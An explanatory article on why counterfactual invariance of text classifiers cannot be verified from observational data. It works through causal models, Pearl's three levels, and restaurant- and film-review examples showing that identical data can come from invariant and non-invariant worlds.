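# Why counterfactual invariance of text models cannot be verified from observational data alone

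## What does it mean for a text model to be counterfactually invariant?

A predictive model is counterfactually invariant to an attribute of its input if its output for each individual case would have been the same had that attribute been different and everything else stayed the same. For a text model, the attribute might be the genre of the film under review, the author's gender, or the hospital where a medical record was written. Invariance matters because a model trained to predict a label will use whatever correlates with the label in the training data. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2022) describes a classifier that detects diagnoses in medical records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so the classifier gives weight to formatting markers, and its accuracy drops at hospitals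 outside the training set.

People commonly look for this kind of dependence with a stress test, in which they change a part of the text that should not matter and run the model again. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and checking whether a model's predicted sentiment changes. The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which compares two outputs with each other and does not need the correct answer for either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought it to language processing as the "invariance test" in the CheckList framework, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) adapted such tests to large language models.

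A stress test requires some idea of what "the same review, but about Indian food" would be, and the definition of counterfactual invariance makes that idea precise.

### Potential texts and the definition

X is the text, Y is the label the model should predict, and Z is the attribute that should not affect the output. The model is f, and its output is f(X). In the restaurant example, X is the review, Y is the number of stars the diner gave, and Z is the cuisine.

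For one diner on one evening, the potential text X(z) is the review the diner would have written if the cuisine had been z and everything else that affected the review had stayed the same. The diner has one potential text for each cuisine, such as X(Mexican) and X(Indian). The review on the website, X, is the potential text for the restaurant's actual cuisine, so X = X(Mexican) if the restaurant was Mexican.

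Veitch and colleagues call f counterfactually invariant to Z when every pair of values z and z′ satisfies

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

"Almost everywhere" means with probability one, so exceptions may exist, but a randomly drawn review has zero probability of being one. The condition applies only to the model's outputs, so the two potential texts may differ in every sentence. It must also hold for each diner, so equal average outputs for Mexican and Indian reviews are not enough. The flip rate is the probability that the model's output differs between a diner's two potential texts, and a model is invariant when this rate is zero.

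How strict counterfactual invariance is depends on what counts as the model's output. If the output is a probability, a change from 0.91 to 0.90 violates invariance, but if it is a label such as "positive" or "negative", only a change of label does. Exact equality makes little sense for the free-text answers of a large language model, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) requires similar task-relevant behaviour instead. Invariance also doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that returns "positive" for every text is invariant to any change in the text.

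### A causal model of one review

The phrase "would have written" needs a foundation, and a structural causal model supplies one. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution for the noise. A small model of restaurant reviews could have four equations:

- city: C = a(N₁)
- cuisine: Z = b(C, N₂)
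- stars: Y = c(C, N₃)
- text: X = g(Z, Y, N₄)

The city affects which restaurants are on offer and how generous local diners are with their stars. The text then depends on the cuisine and the verdict. The noise terms N₁ to N₄, which this model assumes are independent of each other, stand for everything the equations leave out. N₄, for example, covers the diner's vocabulary, patience and memory of the meal. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, since these terms need not be errors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such background variables often represent the units under study, such as patients, students or customers. Here, one full set of noise values represents one diner on one evening, and the equations determine everything else from those values.

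A causal graph shows the causal assumptions without the formulas, using an arrow from each variable to the variables it may directly affect. Here the arrows are C → Z, C → Y, Z → X, Y → X and X → f(X), where f(X) is the text model's output. The missing arrows are the stronger assumptions. No arrow runs from Z to Y, so in this causal model the cuisine does not affect how many stars the diner gives.

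A graph also implies conditional independences in ordinary data. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one does not help predict the other. Suppose that most of the Indian restaurants in the sample are in a city where diners give five stars freely. Cuisine and stars are then associated across the whole sample but not within each city, because the city is the only source of the association. This is written Z ⊥ Y | C. Anyone with the data can test whether such an independence holds.

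An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. To set the cuisine to Indian, delete Z = b(C, N₂) and put Z = Indian in its place, which Pearl's notation abbreviates to do(Z = Indian). The text equation then gives

X(Indian) = g(Indian, Y, N₄), and likewise X(Mexican) = g(Mexican, Y, N₄).

"Everything else unchanged" means that both potential texts have the same Y and the same N₄. Feder and colleagues explicitly hold the label fixed when they define X(z), which is equivalent in this model, but the two definitions can differ when the attribute affects the label. The procedure assumes that the remaining equations still hold when one is replaced. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and warn that real systems do not always satisfy it. For example, a diner sent to an Indian restaurant by a researcher may well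 write differently from one who chose to go there.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. A seeing question is how often the model returns "positive" among reviews of Indian restaurants, P(f(X) = positive | Z = Indian). A doing question is how often it would return "positive" if every diner ate Indian food, P(f(X) = positive | do(Z = Indian)). An imagining question is whether the model, having returned "positive" for a particular diner's review of a Mexican meal, would still have returned "positive" if that diner had eaten and reviewed Indian food instead.

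Answers at one level do not carry over to the next. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 per cent of the patients who took a drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet if everybody took the drug, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, who tend to survive anyway.

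Wang and colleagues repeat a textbook example to explain the step from doing to imagining. A player who will win $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly calls heads and loses. As a general policy, calling heads is worth exactly as much as calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But this player would have won by calling tails on this toss. Counterfactual invariance belongs to the third level, imagining, because its definition includes two potential texts of the same diner in one equation.

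### What is known and what is missing

The model's function is no mystery. Anyone with access to f can run it on any text, as often as they like, and may even be able to inspect its weights. What nobody has is the text equation g and the noise that went into it, that is, a formula that turns a diner's evening into prose. The gap is therefore on the input side of f. An invented sample of three reviews looks like this:

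| Diner | Cuisine | X(Mexican) | Output | X(Indian) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mexican | "Tasty Mexican food, quick service." | positive | never written | ? |
| B | Indian | never written | ? | "Tasty Indian food, but my mouth burned for an hour." | negative |
| C | Mexican | "Fine. Would go again." | positive | never written | ? |

Every row of an observational dataset is missing an entry, and collecting more rows doesn't help because they are missing it too. Each unit has several potential outcomes but only one of them occurs, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a drug trial, the missing entry is the patient's health under the other treatment. Here it is the text that would have been written if the attribute of interest had been different. If we had that text for every row, we could run the model on it and check invariance by comparing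 the two columns of outputs.

Veitch and colleagues constructed a case where counterfactual invariance can be checked. They took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, drew a random binary Z for each one, and added the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy" to every "the" and "and", depending on Z. Because they had added the suffixes themselves, they could swap them to produce the exact counterfactual version of every review. They then ran their classifiers on both versions and counted how often the label changed. For the best of the trained models, it changed for 1.4 per cent of reviews. No such rule for producing the counterfactual text is known for real reviews, and the same paper calls checking counterfactual invariance on them "impossible". A model with a constant output is a trivial exception, since its output would be the same whatever the counterfactual texts contained.

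### Why a potential text is not a word swap

Filling in diner A's missing review by hand as "Tasty Indian food, quick service" is correct only if A would have written the same sentence with one word changed. At an Indian restaurant, A would have eaten other dishes, might have complained that the food was too spicy, and might have written a paragraph explaining an unfamiliar bread.

The edit falls further short for other attributes. If the attribute (Z) is the diner's mood, Veitch and colleagues remark that a very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, but exchanging "good" for "bad" doesn't change the length. If Z is the author's gender, it could affect the topic, length and tone all at once, which swapping pronouns would not capture. A model whose output depends on the length of the review would pass the Mexican–Indian swap every time, because the swap does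 not change the number of words. It would still fail the definition if diners write more about a cuisine they know less well.

Even a careful editor often can't tell how much of a text should change. Feder and colleagues imagine revising a text from American to British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's country affects only the spelling or the subject matter as well. Answering that requires knowing which arrows belong in the causal graph, and we can't learn this from the text alone. They also mention turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant, which even a fluent human would struggle to do in a meaningful way.

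An edit can also alter things besides the attribute. *Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on this kind of prompting, points out that a one-word gender swap is a clear edit, but that an attribute has to appear in some wording, and the output may depend on that wording. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), intervening on gender inside a language model can also change the professions of a story's protagonists.

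Whether counterfactual pairs are available depends on what Z stands for. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Z is the demographic information that a prompt expresses, and the researchers can build both versions of the prompt from one template because they write the prompts themselves. The template does not supply the text that a person of another gender would have written, so it cannot be used to test whether the output would have been the same had such a person written the prompt.

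### Observational data, verifying and refuting

"Observational data" means records of X, Y and Z that somebody collected without setting Z, such as reviews from a website with their stars and the type of restaurant. Each text comes with one value of the attribute. The model f and its output on every text in the records are assumed known. The supply of records may be unlimited, so that the joint distribution of X, Y and Z is known exactly and there is no sampling error. Pearl states that passive observations cannot answer interventional questions "regardless of how big the data".

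A causal model fits the data if its equations produce the joint distribution of the observed data. Verifying that f is counterfactually invariant means showing that its flip rate is zero in every causal model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions, and refuting it means showing that the flip rate is positive in every such model. If the flip rate is zero in some of these models and positive in others, the data and assumptions are not enough to do either.

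Refuting counterfactual invariance is easier than verifying it. Given a causal graph, an invariant model must satisfy certain conditional independences, so a model that violates any of them is not invariant. But Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that a model can satisfy all of these independences and still not be invariant.

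## How do distributional, interventional and counterfactual invariance differ?

Counterfactual invariance has a weaker version at each of the two lower levels of the causal hierarchy. A model is distributionally invariant if, in observed data, it returns each output with the same frequency for every value of the attribute. It is interventionally invariant if it would return each output with the same frequency whichever value we assigned to everyone. A model can have either property without the other, and it can have both even when changing the attribute would change its output for every unit.

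### The three definitions

Let v be any possible output, such as "positive". A model f is distributionally invariant to Z if, for every v and all values z and z′,

P(f(X) = v | Z = z) = P(f(X) = v | Z = z′).

Distributional invariance means that the model's prediction f(X) has the same distribution for every value of Z, written f(X) ⊥ Z. It can also hold among cases with the same value of another variable S, written f(X) ⊥ Z | S. For restaurant reviews, this conditional version might mean that within each city the model returns "positive" as often for Indian restaurants as for Mexican ones. Both conditions involve only observed variables and the model's predictions, so distributional invariance belongs to the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, seeing.

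Interventional invariance replaces the observed attribute with an assigned one:

P(f(X) = v | do(Z = z)) = P(f(X) = v | do(Z = z′)).

Setting the cuisine to z makes every diner write the potential text X(z), so the left-hand side equals P(f(X(z)) = v). The property therefore means that f(X(z)) and f(X(z′)) have the same distribution. It belongs to the second level, doing.

Counterfactual invariance, written as a probability, is

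P(f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))) = 1.

Unlike the interventional equation, the counterfactual equation puts both potential texts in a single event. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) distinguishes the second (interventional) level from the third (counterfactual) level in this way. A third-level event can combine two mechanisms, such as the original equations and the equations after an intervention, but a second-level event can use only one.

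Suppose the model would return "positive" for 600 of 1,000 diners if all of them ate Mexican food. Interventional invariance means it would also return "positive" for 600 diners if all 1,000 ate Indian food. Counterfactual invariance means it would return "positive" for the same 600 diners in both cases.

### Equal rates in the data, unequal rates under intervention

A shared cause of the attribute and the text can hide an effect of the attribute. Let Z = 1 stand for an Indian restaurant and Z = 0 for a Mexican one, and let an output of 1 mean "positive". Half of the diners live in a city with generous reviewers (U = 1) and half in a city with strict ones (U = 0). Z equals U with probability 0.8, so most restaurants in the generous city are Indian and most in the strict city are Mexican. The output follows

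P(output = 1) = 0.4 − 0.3Z + 0.5U.

The model itself involves no chance. The probabilities arise because diners in the same city write different texts about the same cuisine. In 1,000 reviews, the expected numbers are:

| City | Cuisine | Reviews | Share positive | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Indian | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Generous | Mexican | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Strict | Indian | 100 | 10% | 10 |
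| Strict | Mexican | 400 | 40% | 160 |

The model returns "positive" for 250 of the 500 Indian reviews and 250 of the 500 Mexican ones, so distributional invariance holds exactly.

If we assigned Indian food to all 1,000 diners, 60 per cent of the 500 in the generous city and 10 per cent of the 500 in the strict city would get a positive output, or 35 per cent overall. If we assigned them all Mexican food, the rates would be 90 and 40 per cent, or 65 per cent overall. The rate is 30 percentage points lower with Indian food in each city. The raw data don't show this difference because Indian restaurants are concentrated where positive reviews are common, and the two effects cancel. Interventional invariance therefore fails. Counterfactual invariance also fails, because the overall rate cannot change by 30 points unless the output changes for at least 30 per cent of diners.

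Anyone who knew the city could compare cuisines within each city and find the effect. If the city is not recorded, the data look like data from an invariant model. The exact cancellation depends on the numbers. If Z equalled U with probability 0.9, the observed rates would be 55 per cent for Indian and 45 per cent for Mexican reviews. The model would then seem to favour Indian restaurants, although the rates under intervention would still be 35 and 65 per cent.

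A model can also be counterfactually invariant without being distributionally invariant, so invariance at a higher level does not guarantee it at a lower one. Suppose a model extracts the star rating from the text and returns "positive" for four stars or more. If cuisine has no effect on the stars and every diner mentions them, the flip rate is zero and the model is counterfactually invariant. But suppose also that 90 per cent of diners in the generous city give at least four stars, against 50 per cent in the strict one. With the restaurants distributed as before, the model returns "positive" for 82 per cent of Indian reviews and 58 per cent of Mexican ones. It is therefore not distributionally invariant across the whole dataset, although the two rates are equal within each city.

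Randomly assigning the cuisines would rule out any shared cause of cuisine and text. The rates would then be the same whether we observed a cuisine or set it, so distributional and interventional invariance would coincide.

### Equal rates under intervention, a different output for every diner

For a model that is interventionally but not counterfactually invariant, Fawkes and Evans use the exclusive-or function, written ⊕, which returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Z is a fair coin, N is a second fair coin independent of it, and

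output = Z ⊕ N.

The output equals N when Z is set to 0 and the opposite of N when Z is set to 1. Either way, it is 1 with probability 1/2, so its distribution is the same under both interventions. Because Z and N are independent, its distribution in observational data is also the same for units with Z = 0 and units with Z = 1. Yet changing Z changes the output for every unit, whatever its value of N, so the flip rate is 100 per cent.

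A text model can be interventionally invariant to cuisine without being counterfactually invariant to it. Suppose a model returns "positive" only when a review contains an exclamation mark. Half of the diners use exclamation marks only when they write about Indian food, and the other half only when they write about Mexican food. If an experimenter assigned everyone the same cuisine, the model would return "positive" for half of the reviews, whichever cuisine it was. But every diner's output would change if they were assigned the other cuisine.

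The arithmetic is general for a model with two outputs. Let p₊ be the share of units whose output would change from 0 to 1 if Z changed from 0 to 1, and let p₋ be the share whose output would change from 1 to 0. Then

- difference between the two rates under intervention = p₊ − p₋
- flip rate = p₊ + p₋

Interventional invariance means that p₊ and p₋ are equal, and counterfactual invariance means that both are zero. In the exclusive-or model, both are one half, so the model meets the first condition but not the second. The same can happen with far fewer flips. If the output changed upwards for 5 per cent of diners and downwards for another 5 per cent, the flip rate would be 10 per cent, but p₊ and p₋ would still be equal.

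Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) analyse the same construction in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, using the values 1 and −1 and making the output the product of the attribute and a random sign. They point out that any asymmetry in the noise makes the attribute's effect visible under intervention. If N were 1 with probability 0.6, an experiment on the exclusive-or model would find rates of 60 and 40 per cent, enough to show that the model is not invariant. But the 20-point difference would give little indication that the output changes for everyone.

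### Invariance within groups of similar cases

Between an average over the whole population and a comparison for each diner, there is room for comparisons within groups. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, define such a property for a chosen set of observed variables W. In the notation used here, it is

P(f(X(z)) = v | W = w) = P(f(X(z′)) = v | W = w).

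They describe calculating each side in three steps. Abduction keeps only the units whose observed values match W = w, intervention sets their attribute to z, and prediction works out the distribution of the output. W therefore has the values the units had before the intervention. This differs from the second-level expression P(y | do(x), z), which *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains as setting x first and observing z afterwards. If W is whether a review mentions spice, abduction selects the diners who actually mentioned it, while the second-level expression would select those who mention it after everybody has been sent to an Indian restaurant. When W is empty, abduction keeps every unit, and the definition of Quinzan and colleagues reduces to interventional invariance.

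Fawkes and Evans adapt the definition by always conditioning on the actual attribute too:

P(f(X(z)) = v | W = w, Z = z) = P(f(X(z′)) = v | W = w, Z = z).

For the diners in the generous city who ate Mexican food, the equation holds if the model's outputs on their reviews have the same distribution they would have had if these diners had eaten Indian food instead. Fawkes and Evans call this property distributional counterfactual invariance. "Invariance given W" is shorter and harder to confuse with distributional invariance, which concerns only observed data.

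Counterfactual invariance implies invariance given W for every choice of W, because outputs that are equal for every diner have equal distributions in every group of diners. Invariance given W implies interventional invariance, because averaging these equal distributions over all groups gives equal distributions in the population.

Interventional invariance does not imply invariance given W, and invariance given W does not imply counterfactual invariance. For the first, suppose that assigning Indian instead of Mexican food raises the positive rate from 40 to 60 per cent in one city and lowers it from 60 to 40 per cent in another city of the same size. The overall rate is 50 per cent either way, so the model is interventionally invariant, but it is not invariant given the city. The exclusive-or model shows the second. If all the other variables are independent of the two coins, splitting the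 units by any of them leaves a 50/50 distribution in every group, but every unit's prediction still flips.

### What changes when the group is defined by the output

Fawkes and Evans prove that invariance given W is equivalent to counterfactual invariance when W includes the output, so this choice of W rules out such hidden flips.

Among diners who ate Mexican food and whose reviews the model classified as positive, the output on the Mexican review is "positive" with probability one by definition. Invariance given W requires the same distribution for the reviews they would have written of Indian food, so those outputs must also all be "positive", and none can flip. The same argument applies to every other combination of cuisine and output, and these groups together include all diners, so the flip rate is zero. In the exclusive-or model, the units with Z = 0 and an output of 1 all have N =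 1, so setting Z to 1 would change all their outputs to 0. The equation fails because the probability of an output of 1 in this group is 100 per cent with Z = 0 and 0 per cent with Z set to 1.

Conditioning on the actual attribute is essential here. Quinzan and colleagues allow W to include Z but do not require it, and if W contained only the output, the exclusive-or model would satisfy their equation. The units with an output of 1 are an even mix of those with Z = 0, N = 1 and those with Z = 1, N = 0. Setting Z to either value gives half of them an output of 1, so the flips in opposite directions cancel again. Bareinboim and colleagues give P(y_x | x′, y′) as their typical third-level expression. It is the probability of an outcome y under x for units that in fact had x′ and y′, so it also conditions on both the actual attribute and the actual outcome.

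A corollary shows that when W is the text X, a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when it is invariant given X. This is because the model's output depends only on the text, so conditioning on the text also conditions on the output. Fawkes and Evans use this result to show that counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same had a protected attribute such as race been different, is the same condition as counterfactual invariance.

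### When ordinary data can show invariance given W

For some other choices of W, invariance given W is a property that anyone can test in observational data. W must be a valid adjustment set, which means that comparing cases within its strata and then averaging over the strata gives the effect of an intervention:

P(f(X(z)) = v) = Σ P(f(X) = v | W = w, Z = z) P(W = w), summed over all w.

In the example with the generous and strict cities, U is such a set. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 for Indian food, which is the rate under intervention.

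For a valid adjustment set, Fawkes and Evans prove that invariance given W is equivalent to the conditional independence f(X) ⊥ Z | W. Their proof relies on the condition that usually justifies the formula, namely that within a stratum of W the actual attribute carries no information about the potential outputs. Diners from the same city who ate Indian food can then stand in for those who ate Mexican food:

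P(f(X(z′)) = v | W = w, Z = z) = P(f(X(z′)) = v | W = w, Z = z′) = P(f(X) = v | W = w, Z = z′).

The first equality uses the condition just stated. The second holds because diners who actually had z′ wrote the text X(z′), so their potential output is their observed output. Substituting the last expression into the definition of invariance given W yields f(X) ⊥ Z | W, which involves only observed quantities.

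A valid adjustment set can't include the output or the text if the attribute affects them. Fawkes and Evans also consider sets W containing a variable that the attribute affects and that directly influences the output, as the text does for a text model. They show that no further conditional independences can then establish invariance given W. The choice of W therefore involves a trade-off. If W contains only the city, observational data can determine whether the equation holds, but opposite flips within a city may cancel. Including the text in W prevents this cancellation, but the data then no longer determine whether the equation holds.

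Quinzan and colleagues accept this trade-off. They say that interventions capture properties of a population and that their own counterfactuals capture properties of a subpopulation. They consider comparisons for a single unit "too fine-grained" for their setting. An equality of distributions has the advantage that, in special cases, it is equivalent to something a data analyst can measure.

### One name for several properties

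Papers on the subject do not agree on which property "counterfactual invariance" refers to. Veitch and colleagues require equal outputs for each unit, whereas Quinzan and colleagues require equal distributions given W. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, list several of these notions and then define the term by a further equation. In their definition, a model that diagnoses chest X-rays is counterfactually invariant to an attribute A, such as self-reported race, if its expected prediction satisfies

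E[ŷ | do(A = a), features = z] = E[ŷ | do(A = a′), features = z].

Requiring equal expected values is weaker than requiring equal distributions. A model that gives every patient a 50 per cent probability of disease has the same average output as one that gives half of them 0 per cent and the other half 100 per cent. The features z determine how much weaker the equation is than the definition of Veitch and colleagues. Ma and colleagues assume that each image is a function of the attribute A and other factors, including noise. If z contains all of those factors, it determines the image for each value of A, so the equation compares two individual outputs. If z omits some, different images share the same z, and opposite changes in the model's outputs can cancel in the average.

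The choice of definition also affects how researchers test a model. Ma and colleagues generate a second version of each X-ray with a different attribute. For models that output a class, they propose a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change is zero. For models that output a number, they propose a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. Even with perfect pairs of images, the exclusive-or model would pass the t-test, apart from false alarms, because its changes in the two directions cancel. Counting the pairs with different outputs would show that the model's output depends on the attribute.

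### Why satisfying a signature falls short of invariance

Veitch and colleagues use the term "signature" for the conditional independences that a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy. They give two reasons why a model can satisfy these and still not be counterfactually invariant.

Counterfactual invariance is about individual cases, whereas a signature is about distributions. They note that a weaker property than counterfactual invariance, equal output distributions under intervention, already implies the signature. The exclusive-or model has this weaker property and satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, but its output always flips when Z is changed. If the signature holds within strata, the distributions under intervention must also be equal within each stratum. The two cities with opposite effects don't meet this condition, because their rates are equal overall but unequal within each city.

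The other reason is that f(X) ⊥ Z does not generally imply that Z has no causal effect on f(X). Veitch and colleagues call this behaviour unusual and say it can arise in two ways. The causal graph may omit a common cause of Z and X, as it would if an analyst left the city out of the example with 35 and 65 per cent. The training data may also lack some values of Z. For example, a sample of Mexican and Indian reviews could show equal rates for both, while the model treats reviews of Korean restaurants differently.

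Better data could fix the second problem, for instance by recording the city or adding the missing cuisines, but the mismatch between individuals and distributions would remain. Veitch and colleagues call the gap "a fundamental restriction of using observational data" and regard the signature as in some sense the closest available proxy. Their statement that checking counterfactual invariance is impossible therefore means that observational data can't confirm it, though such data could still refute it.

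### What each property requires

The data that can establish each of these properties depend on its level in the hierarchy. According to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), passive observation supplies samples for the first level and randomisation supplies them for the second. A counterfactual on the third level can be precisely defined and still be impossible to measure with any available experiment, because the samples would have to preserve the dependence between different counterfactuals of the same unit. For reviews, that would mean collecting both potential texts from the same diner. *3 layer causal hierarchy* adds that an analyst can compute counterfactual expressions only from structural equations or known properties of those equations.

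| Property | Level | Data needed to establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional invariance, overall or within strata | Seeing | Records of texts and attributes, plus the variables that define the strata | Whether the outputs would change if somebody set the attribute |
| Interventional invariance | Doing | An experiment that randomises the attribute, or records that include a valid adjustment set | Whether changes in opposite directions cancel across the population |
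| Invariance given W, where W is a valid adjustment set | Imagining, but equivalent to a property on the level of seeing | Records of texts, attributes and W | Whether changes in opposite directions cancel within a group |
| Counterfactual invariance, or equivalently invariance given the text | Imagining | Both potential texts of each unit, or sufficient knowledge of the structural equations | Whether the outputs are correct |

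## How can the same data come from a world where the model is invariant and one where it is not?

Two causal models can produce the same reviews in the same proportions, both in observed data and under every intervention on the attribute, even though a classifier is counterfactually invariant under one model and not under the other. This can happen even when each film review is only two words long.

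### Two worlds with the same reviews

Each review has a tone word, "good" or "bad", and a genre word, "comedy" or "horror". The attribute Z is the film's genre, with Z = 0 for a comedy and Z = 1 for a horror film, and the genre word always matches it. Half of the reviews are of comedies. A fair coin U, independent of Z, stands for everything about the reviewer that affects the tone. If a tone of 1 means "good" and a tone of 0 means "bad", the two worlds differ in a single equation:

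- World A: tone = U
- World B: tone = U ⊕ Z

In world A, half of the reviewers like every film and the other half dislike every film. In world B, half like comedies and dislike horror films, and the other half have the opposite taste. World B is a text version of Fawkes and Evans's exclusive-or model. In both worlds, the same classifier returns "positive" if the tone word in a review is "good" and "negative" if it is "bad", and it ignores the genre word.

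Z and U have four equally likely combinations. For each, the table shows the review the person writes and the review they would have written if the film had been in the other genre.

| Z | U | A: written | A: other genre | B: written | B: other genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | bad comedy | bad horror | bad comedy | good horror |
| 0 | 1 | good comedy | good horror | good comedy | bad horror |
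| 1 | 0 | bad horror | bad comedy | good horror | bad comedy |
| 1 | 1 | good horror | good comedy | bad horror | good comedy |

A dataset contains only the "written" columns. In both worlds, these columns contain each of the four possible reviews once, so each review makes up a quarter of the data. The table also gives the rates under intervention. If an experimenter assigned everyone a comedy, half the reviews would be "good comedy" and half "bad comedy" in either world, and the same split would hold for horror films. But the tone word stays the same in every pair of reviews in world A and changes in every pair in world B.

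| Quantity | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each of the four reviews in the data | 25% | 25% |
| Positive outputs if everyone reviews a comedy | 50% | 50% |
| Positive outputs if everyone reviews a horror film | 50% | 50% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 100% |

Adding a label to the records does not let us tell the worlds apart if the label depends only on the text, such as a reader's opinion of whether the review is favourable. Recording U would let us tell them apart, because the tone always equals U in world A but equals U only for comedies in world B. However, U stands for the influences on the text that nobody recorded.

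### Why inspecting the classifier is not enough

A developer who reads the classifier's code finds a single rule, which does not mention the genre word. The classifier also passes the obvious stress test, because replacing "comedy" with "horror" in any review leaves the output unchanged. The developer would be right to call it invariant in world A, but in world B the same code, with the same test result, has a flip rate of 100 per cent.

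The word swap is misleading in world B for the same reason as the Mexican–Indian swap, because a real change of genre would have changed other words too. Even if interpretability research showed exactly which words a large model uses, we could not tell from that alone whether the model is invariant, because invariance also depends on how the reviewers write. Unless the model's output is constant, we can determine this by inspection only if we have outside knowledge, for instance that genre does not influence the words the classifier reads.

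### Four kinds of reviewer

Worlds A and B are the two extremes of a larger family. We can describe the rest by holding fixed every influence on the review except the genre. The classifier's output is then a function of Z alone, and there are only four functions from {0, 1} to {0, 1}. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (1994) therefore group together all the noise values that lead to the same function. This replaces a noise term of unknown complexity with a four-valued variable, which they call a response-function variable. A causal model then amounts to a probability distribution over functions. *Bounding probabilities of causation through the causal marginal problem* (2023) explains that this removes details that don't affect any counterfactual, such as the scale of the noise. With two binary causes instead of one, there are 16 functions.

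For the film reviews, each function describes a kind of reviewer:

| Kind of reviewer | Output for a comedy | Output for a horror film |
|---|---|---|
| Always negative | negative | negative |
| Always positive | positive | positive |
| Horror fan | negative | positive |
| Comedy fan | positive | negative |

World A contains only the two "always" kinds, and world B contains only the two kinds of fan.

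Balke and Pearl use an example about a party to show why the mix matters. Bob goes to 90 per cent of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90 per cent of those she misses. Tonight neither of them is there. How likely is it that Bob would have come if Ann had? If he misses some of Ann's parties because he is ill or busy, the answer is 90 per cent. But if he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100 per cent, because an angry Bob would have come tonight when Ann stayed away. Both explanations fit the same attendance records.

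### The family of models that fit the same data

Fawkes and Evans use response functions to write down every causal model that could have produced a given dataset, on the assumption that Z and the output have no common cause. Let p₀ be the share of negative outputs among reviews of comedies and p₁ the share among reviews of horror films. Let λ be the share of reviewers who are always negative. The other shares follow:

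- always negative: λ
- always positive: 1 − p₀ − p₁ + λ
- horror fans: p₀ − λ
- comedy fans: p₁ − λ

A negative review of a comedy comes either from someone who is always negative or from a horror fan, so the shares of these two groups must add up to p₀. The same argument for horror films gives the share of comedy fans, and the four shares must sum to 1. Only λ remains free. Since no share can be negative, λ can take any value from max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) to min(p₀, p₁).

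Only the fans' outputs flip, so

flip rate = p₀ + p₁ − 2λ.

For this to be zero, both groups of fans must be empty, which requires p₀ = p₁ = λ. Unequal rates therefore refute invariance. If the rates are equal, with p₀ = p₁ = p, the flip rate is 2(p − λ), and exactly one member of the family is invariant, the one with λ = p. In the film example p is one half, and the family looks like this:

| λ | Always negative | Always positive | Horror fans | Comedy fans | Flip rate |
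|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (world A) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 (world B) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Every row produces the same data, so a larger sample gives a better estimate of p but no estimate of λ. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves for causal models in general that agreement on one level of the hierarchy almost never guarantees agreement on the levels above it.

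*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that Pearl's approach assumes one member of such a family is the true model, even though we usually cannot know which. An extra assumption can single one out. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) adds independence assumptions that make certain counterfactual probabilities computable from conditional probabilities alone. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer's opinion of a comedy is independent of what their opinion of a horror film would have been. Then λ = p², and the flip rate is 2p(1 − p), or 50 per cent when p is one half. The assumption gives the flip rate a definite value, but it also rules out invariance for any model that returns both outputs, without any evidence from the reviews.

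Balke and Pearl mention the assumption that Bob is never spiteful, which would have the opposite effect. The equivalent here is to assume that there are no comedy fans. With equal rates, there can then be no horror fans either, so the classifier must be invariant. In both cases, the data are not enough to reach the conclusion without the assumption about λ.

### No set of independences limits the flip rate

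The conditional independences in a real dataset, even dozens of them across many variables, reveal no more about the flip rate than two output rates do. Proposition 4.4 in Fawkes and Evans states that no set of conditional independences implies any bound on the flip rate, even for a model with two outputs.

The proof places the family above inside a larger model. Let Z and the output follow the family with p equal to one half, and generate all the other variables independently. Every independence that anyone might test then holds, whatever the value of λ. As λ falls from one half to zero, the flip rate takes every value from 0 to 1. An analyst who knows only which independences hold has therefore learned nothing about the flip rate. (Knowing the output rates can help. If the model returns "negative" for only 10 per cent of reviews of either genre, the flip rate cannot exceed 20 per cent.)

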